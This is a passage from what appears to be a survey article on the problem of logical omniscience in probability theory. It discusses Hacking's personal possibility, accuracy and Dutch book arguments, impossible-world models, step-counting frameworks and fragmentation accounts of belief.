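Hacking therefore proposed that credences are incoherent only if someone who knows no more than the bettor could be assured of winning. By this standard, a credence of 0.7 in rain together with 0.7 in no rain is still incoherent. A bookmaker can sell this person a bet that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, for a total of $1.40, and will have to pay back only $1. The bookmaker needs to know only that it will either rain or not, which the bettor knows too.

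Hacking also pointed out that bets pay only when somebody finds out the answer. Suppose A and B are unproved conjectures that nobody yet knows to be equivalent. Someone buys a $1 bet on A for 60 cents and sells a $1 bet on B for 40 cents. If A is then proved, the bettor collects $1 and is 80 cents ahead. The bettor falls 20 cents behind only if somebody later proves B, which might not happen in the bettor's lifetime.

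Defenders of the argument often reply that the money is only an illustration. Ramsey thought that someone who broke the rules of probability would make choices that depended on how the options were worded, which would be absurd. On this view, the mistake is to put two prices on one bet, even if no bookmaker exploits it. But the person betting on the race also puts two prices on one bet. To show that only the person who misses a logical equivalence is irrational, a defender needs a further argument that people ought to know logical facts.

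### Personal possibility

Hacking revised the theory by replacing logical possibility with personal possibility. A statement is personally possible for someone if they do not know that it is false. For a person who has not done the arithmetic, it is personally possible that 1,000,003 is the smallest prime above a million, and also personally possible that it is not. The revised axioms are:

1. P(A) is never negative.
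2. If the person knows that A is a logical truth, P(A) = 1.
3. If the person knows that A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Under the revised axioms, the equivalence rule no longer follows automatically. Its derivation relied on "A or not-B" being a logical truth and on A and not-B excluding each other, and a person now has to know both before the derivation applies. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 are therefore acceptable until the person learns that A and B are equivalent. The person must then change at least one credence.

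This works only if a person can know something without knowing everything that follows from it. Hacking allowed that someone may know A, know that if A then B, and understand how to draw the conclusion, but still not know B because they have not drawn it.

Theories of probability can be ordered by how much logic they assume a person knows. The more logic the person knows, the fewer things they count as possible. The theory that uses personal possibility assumes the least, and the standard theory, which uses logical possibility, assumes the most. A theory in between might assume that the person knows everything a truth table can show, and a stronger one that they know every truth of first-order logic. For twenty tosses of a coin, it hardly matters which theory someone uses, because the person already knows all the relevant logic. For Hacking's binary bettor, only a theory that doesn't assume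 the bettor knows the products can explain why it is worth calculating them.

If the axioms are based on what a person knows, someone who refuses to draw an obvious conclusion does not know it, and so escapes the requirement to be certain of it. Dogramaci, who otherwise accepts Hacking's approach, closes this loophole by basing the requirement on what a person is *in a position* to know. Dogramaci holds that people are in a position to know what follows from their knowledge by one simple step, but not a distant consequence such as Fermat's Last Theorem, unless they have a proof. The requirement also applies only to statements the person is considering or ought to consider. Without that restriction, each simple step would lead to another, and eventually to full omniscience.

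### Which cases the arguments compare

Pettigrew extends Hacking's reply to the accuracy argument. Both arguments reject an option because another is better in every possible case, so their conclusions depend on which cases count as possible. For someone who does not know that A and B are equivalent, there are four:

| Case | Result of the two bets | Score of 0.6 and 0.4 | Score of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
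| A and B are both true | Lose $0.20 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| A and B are both false | Lose $0.20 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Only A is true | Win $0.80 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Only B is true | Lose $1.20 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The standard arguments use only the first two rows. With all four, the bets no longer guarantee a loss, and credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are not more accurate in every case. Suppose the person gives a probability of 0.3 to each of the first three cases and 0.1 to the last, which yields credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. On these probabilities, the two bets break even on average, and the person expects to score 0.48 with their own credences, compared with 0.50 for the alternative.

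Someone who wants the arguments to require logical omniscience has to explain why the last two rows should not count. Pettigrew argues that their impossibility is not enough reason to exclude them. Counting only the actual world would make every losing bet irrational. Counting only what is metaphysically possible, meaning what could really have been the case, is also too strict. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same person, so nothing could have been true of one and false of the other, but someone who did not know this could rationally have had different credences about the two.

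Pettigrew argues that being rational means doing the best one can with limited resources and from a limited point of view. An option is irrational if the person can see from that point of view that another is better. The cases that count are therefore the personally possible ones, which Pettigrew defines as those the person has not ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity. This definition does not depend on a theory of knowledge.

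On this account, a person's credences have to meet stricter conditions as they learn more logic. Suppose someone has credences in three sentences, the third of which means "the first is true or the second is true". Before noticing this, they could have credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, because all eight combinations of true and false are possible for them. Once they notice, only four combinations remain. If they keep their first two credences, their credence in the third sentence must now be at least 0.4 and at most 0.7. If they then learn that the first two sentences exclude each other, it must be exactly 0.7.

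Pettigrew can still use Good's theorem to criticise someone who skips reasoning that would be worth the effort. He therefore does not need to separate obvious logical truths, which everyone must accept, from subtle ones, which people may doubt.

### Ruling out the wrong case

How much Pettigrew's rule requires depends on what counts as ruling out a case, a question Pettigrew sets aside. A student who understands truth tables has in one sense ruled out every case that conflicts with them. If this sense counts, only the logically possible cases remain, and the student must be certain of Peirce's law before filling in its table. To avoid this, Pettigrew has to say that the student rules out cases by working through particular formulas, not just by understanding "if". The theory then needs an account of which work the student has done. Schwarz doubts that there is a simple, systematic model of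 what information a person can readily access, since this may depend on details of how the mind works.

People also rule out cases by mistake. Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, describe Bob, who wants to hang a swing from a tree for his children. Bob calculates whether the tree is strong enough, makes an avoidable error, and becomes certain that the swing is safe. Pettigrew's argument about learning covers only the cases that a person still thinks possible, so it leaves out the case in which the tree breaks.

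This omission matters for the betting argument. In one of Staffel and De Bona's examples, a person becomes certain of E and does not conditionalize. A set of bets then costs them 8 cents if E is true, but can leave them 32 cents ahead if E is false. Staffel and De Bona repair the argument so that it covers every case the person thought possible beforehand. The repaired argument implies that Bob, once certain of the wrong answer, should adjust the rest of his credences just as he would if that answer were right.

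Staffel and De Bona consider three responses reasonable. One is to accept that Bob is rational, because his credences fit together from his own point of view. Another is to add separate rules about when it is reasonable to become certain of something, so that we could criticise Bob's calculation. These rules would have to do much of what logical omniscience does in the standard theory. The third is to return to logical possibility and interpret probability theory as an account of what a person's evidence supports, whether or not they have worked it out.

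### Omniscience as an ideal

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, defends a view of this third kind, arguing that logical facts themselves give everyone conclusive justification for believing them. This holds even for truths a person will never manage to prove, since reasoning only helps them use the justification they already have. Ordinary standards of rationality take human limits into account, so they allow a student to doubt Peirce's law. Any doubt about a logical truth is a failure by ideal standards, which ignore those limits.

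Smithies thinks that logical omniscience is a true requirement of ideal rationality, unlike the idealisations that scientists use for convenience. For example, a common model of predators and prey treats the number of animals as a continuous quantity. The model is useful even though everyone knows that animals come in whole numbers.

The philosopher Richard Foley objected in 1993 that knowing every fact about the world is as much an ideal as knowing every fact of logic, yet nobody thinks ideal rationality requires the first. Smithies replies with a thought experiment about a demon that makes false things seem true. If the demon gives someone false experiences of their surroundings, the person can remain rational while being wrong about almost everything. But if the demon makes contradictions seem true and the person believes them, it seems to have damaged their rationality.

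This example counts against the view that rationality depends only on how things seem to the person, but it involves very simple logical errors. Someone who believes contradictions is not much like someone who does not know a remote digit of π, and we can judge the first irrational without judging the second. Smithies acknowledges that we do not ordinarily consider every gap in logical knowledge irrational, and explains this by the distinction between ideal and ordinary standards.

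David Christensen argued in 2004 that logical omniscience is the complete absence of one kind of mistake. In his example, Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, and that she is near one, but not that she is in danger. Cherry shares the general belief about grizzlies but has no idea that Kelly is near a cub. Neither is confident that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has made a mistake in reasoning. Someone who never made a mistake like Kelly's, however complicated the reasoning, would be logically omniscient. Christensen compares this with chess, where everyone understands the sense in which even Garry Kasparov falls short of perfect play.

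Dogramaci argues that no reading of "ideally rational" makes the requirement of logical omniscience defensible. If it means ignoring human limits in the way a physicist ignores friction, it only makes the theory simpler, and that is no reason to believe the theory's absurd consequences. If it means obeying every norm of rationality without exception, an ideally rational person need not have unlimited memory or speed, because "Calculate faster!" is not a norm of rationality. An ideal also need not be something anyone ought to achieve. For example, nobody ought to count the jellybeans in every jar with perfect accuracy, even though someone who did would be an ideal counter of jellybeans.

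Dogramaci explains Kelly's mistake with a principle from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who advised people not to clutter their minds with pointless conclusions such as "birds fly or the moon is made of cheese". People need to draw a conclusion only if they are, or ought to be, interested in it and it follows simply from what they know. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and she could find out in one simple step. Dogramaci argues that the comparison with chess fails because a chess player has to move on each turn, while a believer can often form no opinion.

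This last point does not apply to someone who has to bet on a digit of π, because that person has good reason to be interested in the answer. In that case, Dogramaci has to rely on the other part of the principle, that the digit does not follow from the person's knowledge by a simple step. A defender of the ideal can ask why the number of steps should matter to someone perfectly rational. Dogramaci answers that rationality is not about computing power, but acknowledges that this rests on an intuition about the concept of rationality.

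Another objection is that the ideal can conflict with following the evidence. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem correctly, then learns from a reliable doctor that a drug has probably impaired their reasoning without their noticing. Remaining certain of the theorem seems dogmatic. *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* argues that the same is true even of an agent who never makes mistakes, because such an agent can still receive evidence that it has made one. Smithies holds that such evidence can stop people from using their justification for a logical truth but cannot remove that justification. On this view, the mathematician would have conclusive justification for a belief they could not reasonably hold.

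Pettigrew keeps logical omniscience as a requirement for agents that can reason without spending time or effort. This gives a different reply to Foley, since these agents would still need time or effort to make observations. But if we imagined an agent that could also observe everything without time or effort, the same argument would require it to know every fact about the world. The difference between logic and observation then comes from our choice of which limits to remove.

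A computer with no deadlines or memory limits would still not be logically omniscient. No program can compute coherent credences for arithmetic if it gives even a few basic axioms a positive credence. Pettigrew's unlimited agent would therefore have to do something no computer can do, such as complete infinitely many steps of reasoning. Even if omniscience is the right requirement for that agent, it does not follow that a person who lacks it has made a mistake.

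Hacking doubted that there are normative theories at all. If he was right, nobody needs to decide which rung of the ladder describes how people ought to think. Each rung describes a reasoner with a certain amount of logical knowledge, and we can choose whichever suits the problem.

### Whether coming closer to the ideal helps

An ideal that nobody can reach might still be worth approaching, but this needs an argument. The philosopher Julia Staffel explains why with the example of a job application in University of Colorado Boulder's *Philosopher explores what it means be imperfectly rational* (2021). Only the successful applicant gets the benefits of the job, so coming second may be no better than coming much further down the list. If coherence were like this, a person who could not be fully coherent would gain nothing by becoming less incoherent.

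Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) argues that credences closer to coherence are generally more accurate and better at guiding action, and that measures of the distance between a person's credences and coherent ones can make this precise. In the example of A and B, moving halfway to the diagonal changes the credences from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.45. The score improves from 0.52 to 0.505, whether A and B are both true or both false, and the guaranteed loss falls from 20 cents to 10.

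But becoming less incoherent does not always make a person more accurate. If they changed their credences to 0.9 and 0.8 instead, the guaranteed loss would also fall to 10 cents, but the score would rise from 0.52 to 1.45 if A and B were both false. Only a move towards the nearest coherent credences is certain to improve accuracy, and the person has to know that A and B are equivalent to make that move on purpose. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for logical relations that the person already knows, and Hacking's revised axioms also cover those.

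A person who does not know the relevant logic may not be able to tell which direction leads to the ideal. *Settling the Unsettled* notes that most people would understandably have a credence of 0.5 in an unproved mathematical theorem. Like the respondents to Gasarch's poll, they would not know whether to move towards 0 or 1.

Meeting one more of the ideal's requirements can even take a person further from the ideal. Suppose the axioms refute a conjecture C, and D is equivalent to C. A mathematician who is certain of the axioms has a credence of 0.9 in C, after checking many cases, and 0.1 in D, which they have hardly studied. They then learn that C and D are equivalent and raise their credence in D to 0.9. They now obey the equivalence rule for this pair, but their score has worsened from 0.82 to 1.62, and they are further from the only coherent credences, which are 0 in both C and D.

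The mathematician could have guaranteed an improvement by moving both credences to 0.5, which scores 0.50 whether C is true or false. But someone who trusts the evidence from the checked cases would expect credences of 0.9 in both statements to score 0.18, and so would have good reason to prefer them.

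## Theories that weaken the logic or add impossible worlds

A mathematician who does not know that two statements are equivalent can have good reasons to trust one more than the other. To allow this, several theories keep the axioms of probability but reinterpret the logical terms in them, so that fewer statements count as logical truths and fewer pairs as equivalent. Garber treated statements of the form "h entails e" as simple sentences, and Hacking used personal possibility. Other theories limit which proofs a person must respect, or add worlds in which logic fails.

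### Proofs from a limited stock of sentences

In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Haim Gaifman limited which proofs constrain a person's credences. The theory starts with a finite set of sentences the person is considering and a restricted kind of deduction within that set. If a restricted proof leads from A to B, the credence in B must be at least the credence in A. Entailments without such a proof place no constraint on the person's credences.

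Suppose an envelope contains a large number N, and a friend who is usually right says that N is divisible by 6. Someone might then have a credence of 0.8 in "N is divisible by 6" but only 1/3 in "the digits of N add up to a multiple of 3". But the first statement entails the second, because every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 3, and the digits of every multiple of 3 add up to a multiple of 3.

Suppose the person can take each of these steps separately. If "N is divisible by 3" is not in the stock, no permitted proof connects the two statements, so the credences are acceptable. Once the person thinks of that sentence, the proof can be completed, and they must raise their credence in the statement about the digits, lower their credence in what the friend said, or do both.

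Restricting the proofs can make coherence much easier to check. In a simple version of the theory, a computer applies the permitted rules to the sentences in the stock until nothing new appears, without needing a truth table. But this check can miss many incoherent credences. For example, credences of 0.7 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.2 in "A and B" would pass if "A or B" is not in the stock, even though there is a Dutch book against them.

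Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane object that it is unclear what settles a bet in Gaifman's system. Suppose the number in the envelope, N, settles the bets. If N is divisible by 6, its digits must add up to a multiple of 3, so a person who buys a $1 bet on divisibility for 80 cents and sells a $1 bet on the digits for 33 cents is certain to lose at least 47 cents. The restricted deduction could settle the bets instead, but it may never prove or disprove either statement.

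They also ask why anyone's uncertainty should match a restricted logic. In a version of their die example, "the roll is not a six, or it is even" is true however the die lands, because {6} is a subset of {2, 4, 6}. Yet its truth-functional form, "not-p or q", is false in one row of its truth table. A system based only on the form of sentences therefore allows doubt about something that every dice player knows. If its rules cover truth tables, it also requires certainty about Peirce's law, which is much less obvious.

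Someone could add the fact that six is even as a premise, but the reason for adding it rather than some obscure theorem would be that people know it. The theory would then depend on what each person knows, as Hacking's does, and the restricted logic would explain very little.

### Worlds where logic fails

The logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that a person believes whatever is true in every world that is possible as far as they can tell. Since logical truths are true in every possible world, this implied logical omniscience. In 1975 Hintikka added impossible worlds, which look possible to the person but are not logically possible. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, apply this idea to credences. Each world has a weight, and the credence in a statement is the total weight of the worlds, possible or impossible, where it is true.

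Three worlds are enough to give equivalent sentences different credences. "Ann is at home" is equivalent to "if (if Ann is at home then the lights are on) then Ann is at home". Someone who has not noticed the equivalence might weight the three worlds as follows.

| World | Weight | "Ann is at home" | The longer sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (possible) | 0.5 | true | true |
| 2 (possible) | 0.3 | false | false |
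| 3 (impossible) | 0.2 | false | true |

Their credence is 0.5 in the short sentence and 0.7 in the long one. If they fill in a truth table, they will find that world 3 is impossible and can set its weight to zero. Dividing the other weights by 0.8 then gives both sentences a credence of 0.625. This is ordinary conditionalization, so the model treats logical discoveries the same way as observations.

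In 2011, Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella compared impossible worlds with several other models of limited reasoners, including one in which people believe only statements they are aware of. In some settings these models can all describe the same states of belief, but adding probabilities can change what each can describe.

How much logic the credences must respect depends on which impossible worlds the theory allows. Hintikka used a construction by Veikko Rantala that treats "every" and "some" as draws from an urn. The urn's contents stay the same in a normal world, but they can change between draws in Rantala's worlds. A person who can follow only a few draws may not notice the difference, so the theory lets them doubt statements with many nested uses of "every" and "some". But "and", "or" and "not" work normally in these worlds, so the person still has to recognise every truth-functional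 equivalence. For example, they must give credence 0 to the colouring formula for 7,825 numbers.

Other theories let impossible worlds break the laws of classical logic but require them to obey a weaker logic. Intuitionistic logic, for example, does not include Peirce's law, so the student with the truth table could doubt it. But the student would still have to be certain of every intuitionistic truth. There are fewer of these than classical truths, but recognising them is PSPACE-complete for formulas built from "and", "or", "not" and "if". Most complexity theorists think this is harder than any problem in NP or coNP, including recognising the classical truths among the same formulas.

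Some weak logics are easy to compute with but leave out inferences that everyone makes. In 1984 Hector Levesque described a logic whose worlds can make a statement both true and false, or neither. A computer can quickly check whether one list of clauses follows from another in this logic. But someone who believes "p" and "not-p or q" need not believe q, because p can be both true and false in a world where q is not true.

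Skipper and Bjerring object that theories that weaken the logic misidentify why people fall short of omniscience. People have limited time and memory for reasoning in any logic, so they do not reason perfectly in a weaker one either. A theory that makes them omniscient about intuitionistic logic still has the original problem.

### How easy steps add up to omniscience

An impossible world cannot obey every obvious inference and break only the entailments that need long proofs, as Skipper and Bjerring explain. Suppose a world obeys every inference that is obvious to ordinary people, such as the step from "it is sunny and windy" to "it is sunny". If A entails B, a proof of B from A is a series of these easy steps. So if A is true in that world, every later line of the proof is true there too, including B. The world therefore obeys all of logic.

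*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) makes the same argument directly about credences. If a person is never less confident in a claim than in something that obviously entails it, their confidence never falls along a chain of obvious entailments, however long. What counts as obvious is vague, but the argument works wherever we draw the line, as long as the obvious steps are enough to build every proof.

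One could relax the requirement and let credences fall slightly at each step. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and each step fails in a different group of worlds that carries 1 per cent of the total weight. A person could then be certain of the premise and have no confidence in the conclusion, even though they almost respect every step. This avoids omniscience about long proofs, but it also lets someone be certain that it is sunny and windy and only 99 per cent sure that it is sunny. It also still requires a credence of at least 0.8 in anything that follows from a certainty in 20 steps, even if the person has never thought of those steps.

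### Whether anything is still required

If worlds that obey all the easy logical steps bring back omniscience, the remaining option is to let any set of sentences count as a world. "Ann is at home" could then be true in a world where "Ann is at home or the lights are on" is not. This removes logical omniscience entirely, but it also makes any pattern of credences acceptable. Theories of this kind therefore have to either require people to know all of logic or require nothing of them.

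Dogramaci argues that a similar theory by the philosopher Robbie Williams requires nothing of anyone. Williams replaces logical possibilities with "doxastic" ones, which are ways the person thinks the world might be. One motive is that philosophers reasonably disagree about whether "P or not-P" is true in every case, because of paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". A person who is unsure which side is right should be able to have a credence below 1 in some sentences of that form.

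Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow, 0.5 in snow, and 0.75 in rain or snow. If they think rain and snow can't both happen, they have broken the additivity axiom. But we could instead describe them as thinking it might both rain and snow, which makes their credences acceptable. Dogramaci thinks we should always choose the second description, because it is never correct to call someone irrational when we could instead credit them with another possibility. Even a student who is certain that they think but doubts that they exist would then be rational, because they would be treating thinking without existing as possible.

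Dogramaci gives no further argument for this principle of charity, which seems too generous. If the person insists that it cannot both rain and snow, we have independent evidence that their opinions conflict. But they could remove the conflict by deciding that both might happen, and nothing in the theory makes that a worse response than correcting their credences.

Williams suggested two ways to restrict what counts as possible for a person. The first counts only the possibilities the person has good reason to take seriously. The second counts only classical possibilities for anyone who accepts classical logic, whatever they say about particular cases. The second restriction would give the theory some force, but Dogramaci points out that anyone who accepts classical logic and is confident of the axioms of arithmetic would then have to be confident of Fermat's Last Theorem before seeing a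 proof. Williams agreed that the theory does not solve this part of the problem.

### Norms for reasoning over time

The probability axioms apply to a person's credences at one moment, regardless of how the person arrived at them. Dogramaci proposes norms for changing credences by reasoning, and thinks that these explain whatever is right about the axioms. The main ones, for statements that a person is or ought to be considering, are these:

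- If the person has evidence that puts them in a position to know A, they must become certain of A on the basis of that evidence.
- If they are in a position to know that A and B are not both true, they must use that knowledge to make their credence in "A or B" equal the sum of the other two.
- If they are in a position to know that A is not true without B, and they are less confident of B than of A, they must raise their credence in B or lower their credence in A.
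- If they are in a position to know that exactly one of several statements is true, they must make their credences in those statements add up to 1.

A detective who knows that either the butler or the maid committed a murder, and that they did not do it together, must therefore have credences in the two suspects' guilt that add up to 1. Dogramaci keeps the last norm, even though a person could get the same result from the others, because the detective reasons directly from the list of suspects. A list of the ways people ought to reason does not have to be as short as possible, as mathematicians want a list of axioms to be.

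These norms also depend on how a person reaches a conclusion. Someone could arrive at suitable credences through bizarre reasoning, and so satisfy the axioms without having reasoned well.

The norms cover only statements that a person is or ought to be considering, so requiring people to follow easy steps no longer requires them to be omniscient. Someone who considers every line of a proof and can see that each follows from the last is still required to follow it to its conclusion, but that is reasonable, because by then the person has the proof.

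The norms often do not specify which credence to change or by how much. After discovering that A entails B, a person may raise their credence in B or lower their credence in A. Garber made the same complaint about Good's "evolving probability". Dogramaci also found it hard to state when a credence of 1 is too high. A credence of 1 does not always require knowledge, since someone may be certain that a real number picked at random will not be 42 without being able to know it.

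### Counting steps of inference

Skipper and Bjerring respond to the dilemma by counting any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences as an impossible world. They represent a person's logical ability separately, with a number n, the most inference steps the person can make, and a list of the rules the person can use. A n-entails B if the person can infer B from A in at most n steps.

Unlike ordinary entailment, n-entailment is not always transitive. Suppose the only rule is that a person may infer either part of an "and" statement. Someone limited to one step can infer "A and B" from "(A and B) and (A and B)", or A from "A and B", but cannot infer A from "(A and B) and (A and B)", because that takes two steps.

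Reasoning changes the worlds that a person considers possible. A person may add to each impossible world any sentences that they can derive from its contents in n steps, without changing the world's weight. For example, suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in "it will rain" but only 0.5 in "it will rain or snow", because worlds with a total weight of 0.2 contain the first sentence but not the second. One step of reasoning adds the missing sentence to those worlds and raises the credence in "it will rain or snow" to 0.7.

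Skipper and Bjerring prove that this works in general. If A n-entails B and the person's credence in A is x, n steps of reasoning can bring their credence in B to at least x. The person can also become certain of any logical truth they can prove in n steps. Before this reasoning, their credences don't have to respect even the simplest entailment.

The framework needs a new definition of conditional credence. The standard one divides P(A and B) by P(B), but an impossible world can contain A and B without containing "A and B". Skipper and Bjerring therefore define the credence in A given B as the total weight of the worlds that contain both A and B, whether or not they contain "A and B", divided by the total weight of the worlds that contain B. Bayes' theorem still holds under this definition.

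A more serious difficulty is that reasoning only adds sentences to worlds, so it can raise credences in ordinary statements but never lower them. In the example about Ann, world 3 contains "Ann is not at home" and the longer sentence, from which a person can derive "Ann is at home". After enough steps, the world contains both "Ann is at home" and "Ann is not at home" but keeps its weight of 0.2. The person then has a credence of 0.7 that Ann is at home and 0.5 that she is not. Similarly, scientists who derived a false prediction from a theory could become more confident that the theory is false without becoming less confident that it is true. To avoid this, the framework needs another rule that removes a world when the person finds a contradiction in it.

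Franz Berto and Mark Jago raised a different worry, that the framework describes what people can infer rather than what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if people ought to do only what they can do, describing their abilities at least rules out some demands. They also doubt that a formal theory should tell people which inferences to make, and cite Harman's advice against mental clutter. They compare making inferences to collecting evidence, where nobody expects probability theory to list every observation a person should make.

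This partly answers the dilemma. The framework distinguishes a capable reasoner from an incapable one, which a theory of impossible worlds alone cannot do. But it gives no grounds for criticising someone who could make a thousand inferences and is still more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Such criticism would require combining the framework with norms like Dogramaci's, or with Hacking's comparison of the effort and benefits of thinking.

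### Uncertainty about what sentences mean

Giving equivalent sentences different credences also causes problems for decision theory. Elga and Rayo consider someone who can press a piano key with the ring finger of their left hand. We can describe this act as "use the second finger from the left" or "use the fourth finger from the right". If the equivalence rule does not hold, the two descriptions can have different expected utilities, so the theory has to specify which to use. It also has to specify how to describe evidence, because someone who walks outside and sees the weather could conditionalize on "it is sunny and windy" or "it is windy and sunny" and end up with different credences. Elga and Rayo do not think these questions are unanswerable, but a theory that keeps the equivalence rule avoids them.

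The philosopher Robert Stalnaker keeps the rule by applying it to what sentences express. In his account, a belief is a state that a person would be in, under good conditions, only if what they believe were true. If such a state indicates A, it also indicates everything that A entails. The natural objects of belief are therefore sets of possible worlds, and equivalent sentences express the same set. A person can have only one credence in a set of worlds, but they can be unsure which set a sentence expresses.

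In a 2026 blog post, *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes someone in a T-shirt who may be confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but unsure whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, which is the same temperature. The person knows how warm it is but not how the Fahrenheit scale works. Similarly, for Stalnaker, a student who doubts Peirce's law is unsure whether a string of symbols expresses a truth. Whether it does is an ordinary fact about language, because the symbols could have meant something else.

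Stalnaker recognised that this is not enough. Suppose a student knows that each axiom sentence of a logical system expresses a truth, and that its rules lead from true sentences only to true sentences. These facts are also about language, and they entail that every theorem sentence expresses a truth. If the student knows everything that follows from what they know, they must know this about every theorem.

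Stalnaker therefore added that a mind can be divided into fragments, each a coherent set of beliefs that guides the person in some situations and not in others. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, describe an example from David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but Lewis did not use them all at once. Similarly, a student could know some axioms in one fragment and a rule of inference in another, and fail to draw the conclusion because they have not put the two together.

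Not all mathematical ignorance seems to be about language. Hartry Field compared someone who thinks a compass and unmarked ruler can trisect a 60-degree angle with someone who thinks a particular map needs more than four colours. Neither belief could be true, so both correspond to the same empty set of worlds, but the first person will reach for a compass and the second for coloured pencils. Field doubted that different attitudes to sentences could explain this difference, or that dividing up a person's beliefs would help much.

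### A decision theory for Watson

Elga and Rayo use Stalnaker's two ideas to build a decision theory. In their main example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a difficult logic problem by noon. Watson has never seen the problem and has only seconds left. Moriarty has accidentally left a note with the answer within Watson's easy reach. Looking at the note is reasonable, but under standard theory Watson is already certain of the answer, so the slight effort of looking would be wasted.

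Elga and Rayo represent Watson's state of mind by a table that gives a coherent probability function for each of various situations. In their example, a crossword puzzle asks for a six-letter English word ending in "MT", and someone may be stuck even though they know how to spell "dreamt". The probability they use for "dreamt" ending in "MT" is high when the word comes up in conversation but low while they stare at the blanks. In each situation, the person should choose the act with the highest expected utility under that situation's probabilities.

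Each of these functions assigns probabilities to sets of possible worlds and obeys the equivalence rule. Logical uncertainty is possible because in some of these worlds, words such as "and" and "or" do not have their usual meanings. If a person is attending to A and to B, the function for that situation must treat "A and B", "A or B" and "not-A" in the usual way, but it need not do so for sentences the person is not attending to. A person can therefore respect each obvious entailment in some situation without respecting all of them at once.

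Watson next has to decide whether to pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. The sentence joins three parts with "and":

- it is sunny and not windy, or it is sunny;
- it is not both windy and sunny;
- it is sunny and windy, or it is windy.

The bet is a sure loss, because the first part of the sentence is equivalent to "it is sunny" and the last to "it is windy", which contradicts the middle part. Watson does not see this at once. As he attends to each part, he learns how its words work and conditionalizes on that information, and his probability for the whole sentence eventually falls to 0.

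Thinking is one of Watson's options, so we can use the theory to assess it as Hacking did for the binary bettor, but now with coherent credences. If Watson starts with a probability of 0.2, taking the bet at once is worth £15 to him on average, and working out the answer first is worth £19. He should therefore work out the answer first if the time and effort are worth less than £4 to him.

The rule about attention is sometimes too strict. Elga and Rayo credit Dogramaci with the example of a card player who gives probability 4/52 to "the next card is an ace", 13/52 to "the next card is a heart", and 1/52 to the ace of hearts. While the player is thinking about the first two claims, the theory requires them to give "ace or heart" a probability of 16/52 immediately. Many people would need a moment to work that out, and they do not seem irrational in the meantime. Elga and Rayo accept this as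 a limit of a simple model, and expect that a realistic account of what is obvious to people would be too messy to state in a short formula.

### Omniscience inside a fragment

Bjerring and Tang argue that logical omniscience returns inside each fragment. Suppose that, within one fragment, a student knows some premises and the general rule that whenever "A" and "if A then B" express truths, so does "B". The premises and the rule then hold in every world that the fragment leaves open, and so does everything that can be derived from the premises by using the rule, in any number of steps. The student therefore knows all of these conclusions at once, including ones that would take years to derive.

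One reply is that people never have even a few premises and a general rule together in one fragment. Bjerring and Tang know of no evidence from cognitive science that minds are so divided. Such extreme fragmentation would also make it hard to explain how people manage simple inferences, as Elga and Rayo want their theory to do.

Another reply is that a student may know the general rule without recognising a particular case of it, as often happens with complicated formulas. But Bjerring and Tang assume that the student understands the premises, so it is unclear what would stop the student from recognising that the rule applies.

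Elga and Rayo could say that the student is not yet attending to the conclusion of the next step. To test this reply, Bjerring and Tang suppose that someone is attending to A, B and the rule for "and". Applying the rule gives "A and B", and applying it again gives "B and (A and B)". Bjerring and Tang find it hard to see how the person could fail to attend to this last sentence while attending to all of its parts.

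Pettigrew's account faced a similar difficulty with the student who understands truth tables but has not yet filled in the one for Peirce's law. To allow the student to doubt the law, Elga and Rayo must deny that any single function in the student's table of probability functions gives probability 1 to the general rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". They can deny this because they treat belief as a feature of the whole table. On their view, the student believes the rules by being disposed to apply them to whatever sentences come up, even if no single function includes the rules in full.

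Bjerring and Tang doubt that a similar reply works. It needs an account of how fragments combine when someone uses a rule, and it does not rule out that a student could also have the general rule in mind as a single piece of information. First-year logic students do seem to have such knowledge, and having to deny this to avoid omniscience is a serious weakness in a theory.

### How people store and retrieve information

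Schwarz thinks that both impossible worlds and existing models of fragments leave out the main problem, which is how people store and retrieve information. Suppose a chess player makes a move that lets the opponent force checkmate in two moves. The player knows how every piece moves and could follow an explanation of the mistake without learning any new fact. Schwarz asks what the impossible world in which the move was safe would be like. Perhaps the opponent's bishop cannot reach its square there, or its arrival is no threat. The player believed neither of these things, but had not put together the information they already had.

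Schwarz's example from arithmetic is the rule that a number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3. For a number with digits a and b, the reason is that

10a + b = 9a + (a + b).

Since 9a is divisible by 3, a two-digit number 10a + b and the sum of its digits, a + b, leave the same remainder when divided by 3. Schwarz explained this to a daughter, aged ten, and thinks she already knew every step. The explanation only helped her see what followed from those steps. It did not teach her what any of the words meant, so uncertainty about language does not seem to explain why she needed it.

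Fragments fit these cases better than impossible worlds do, but Schwarz considers fragments too crude. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result, but fail when they need seven or eight. The fragmentation models Schwarz knows of do not explain this difference. A person may also have information in a form that is hard to convert into the form they need, or may have no quick way to search for it. In the crossword puzzle, for example, people look up words by sound or meaning far more easily than by their last two letters.

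Schwarz wants a model of access to information that does not depend on the details of human psychology or assume that people store what they know as sentences. Nobody has yet worked out such a model, and Schwarz does not propose a rule for assigning credences in the meantime, so someone who has to bet on a digit of π would still need another way to set their odds.

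## Theories that treat coherence as a goal approached over time

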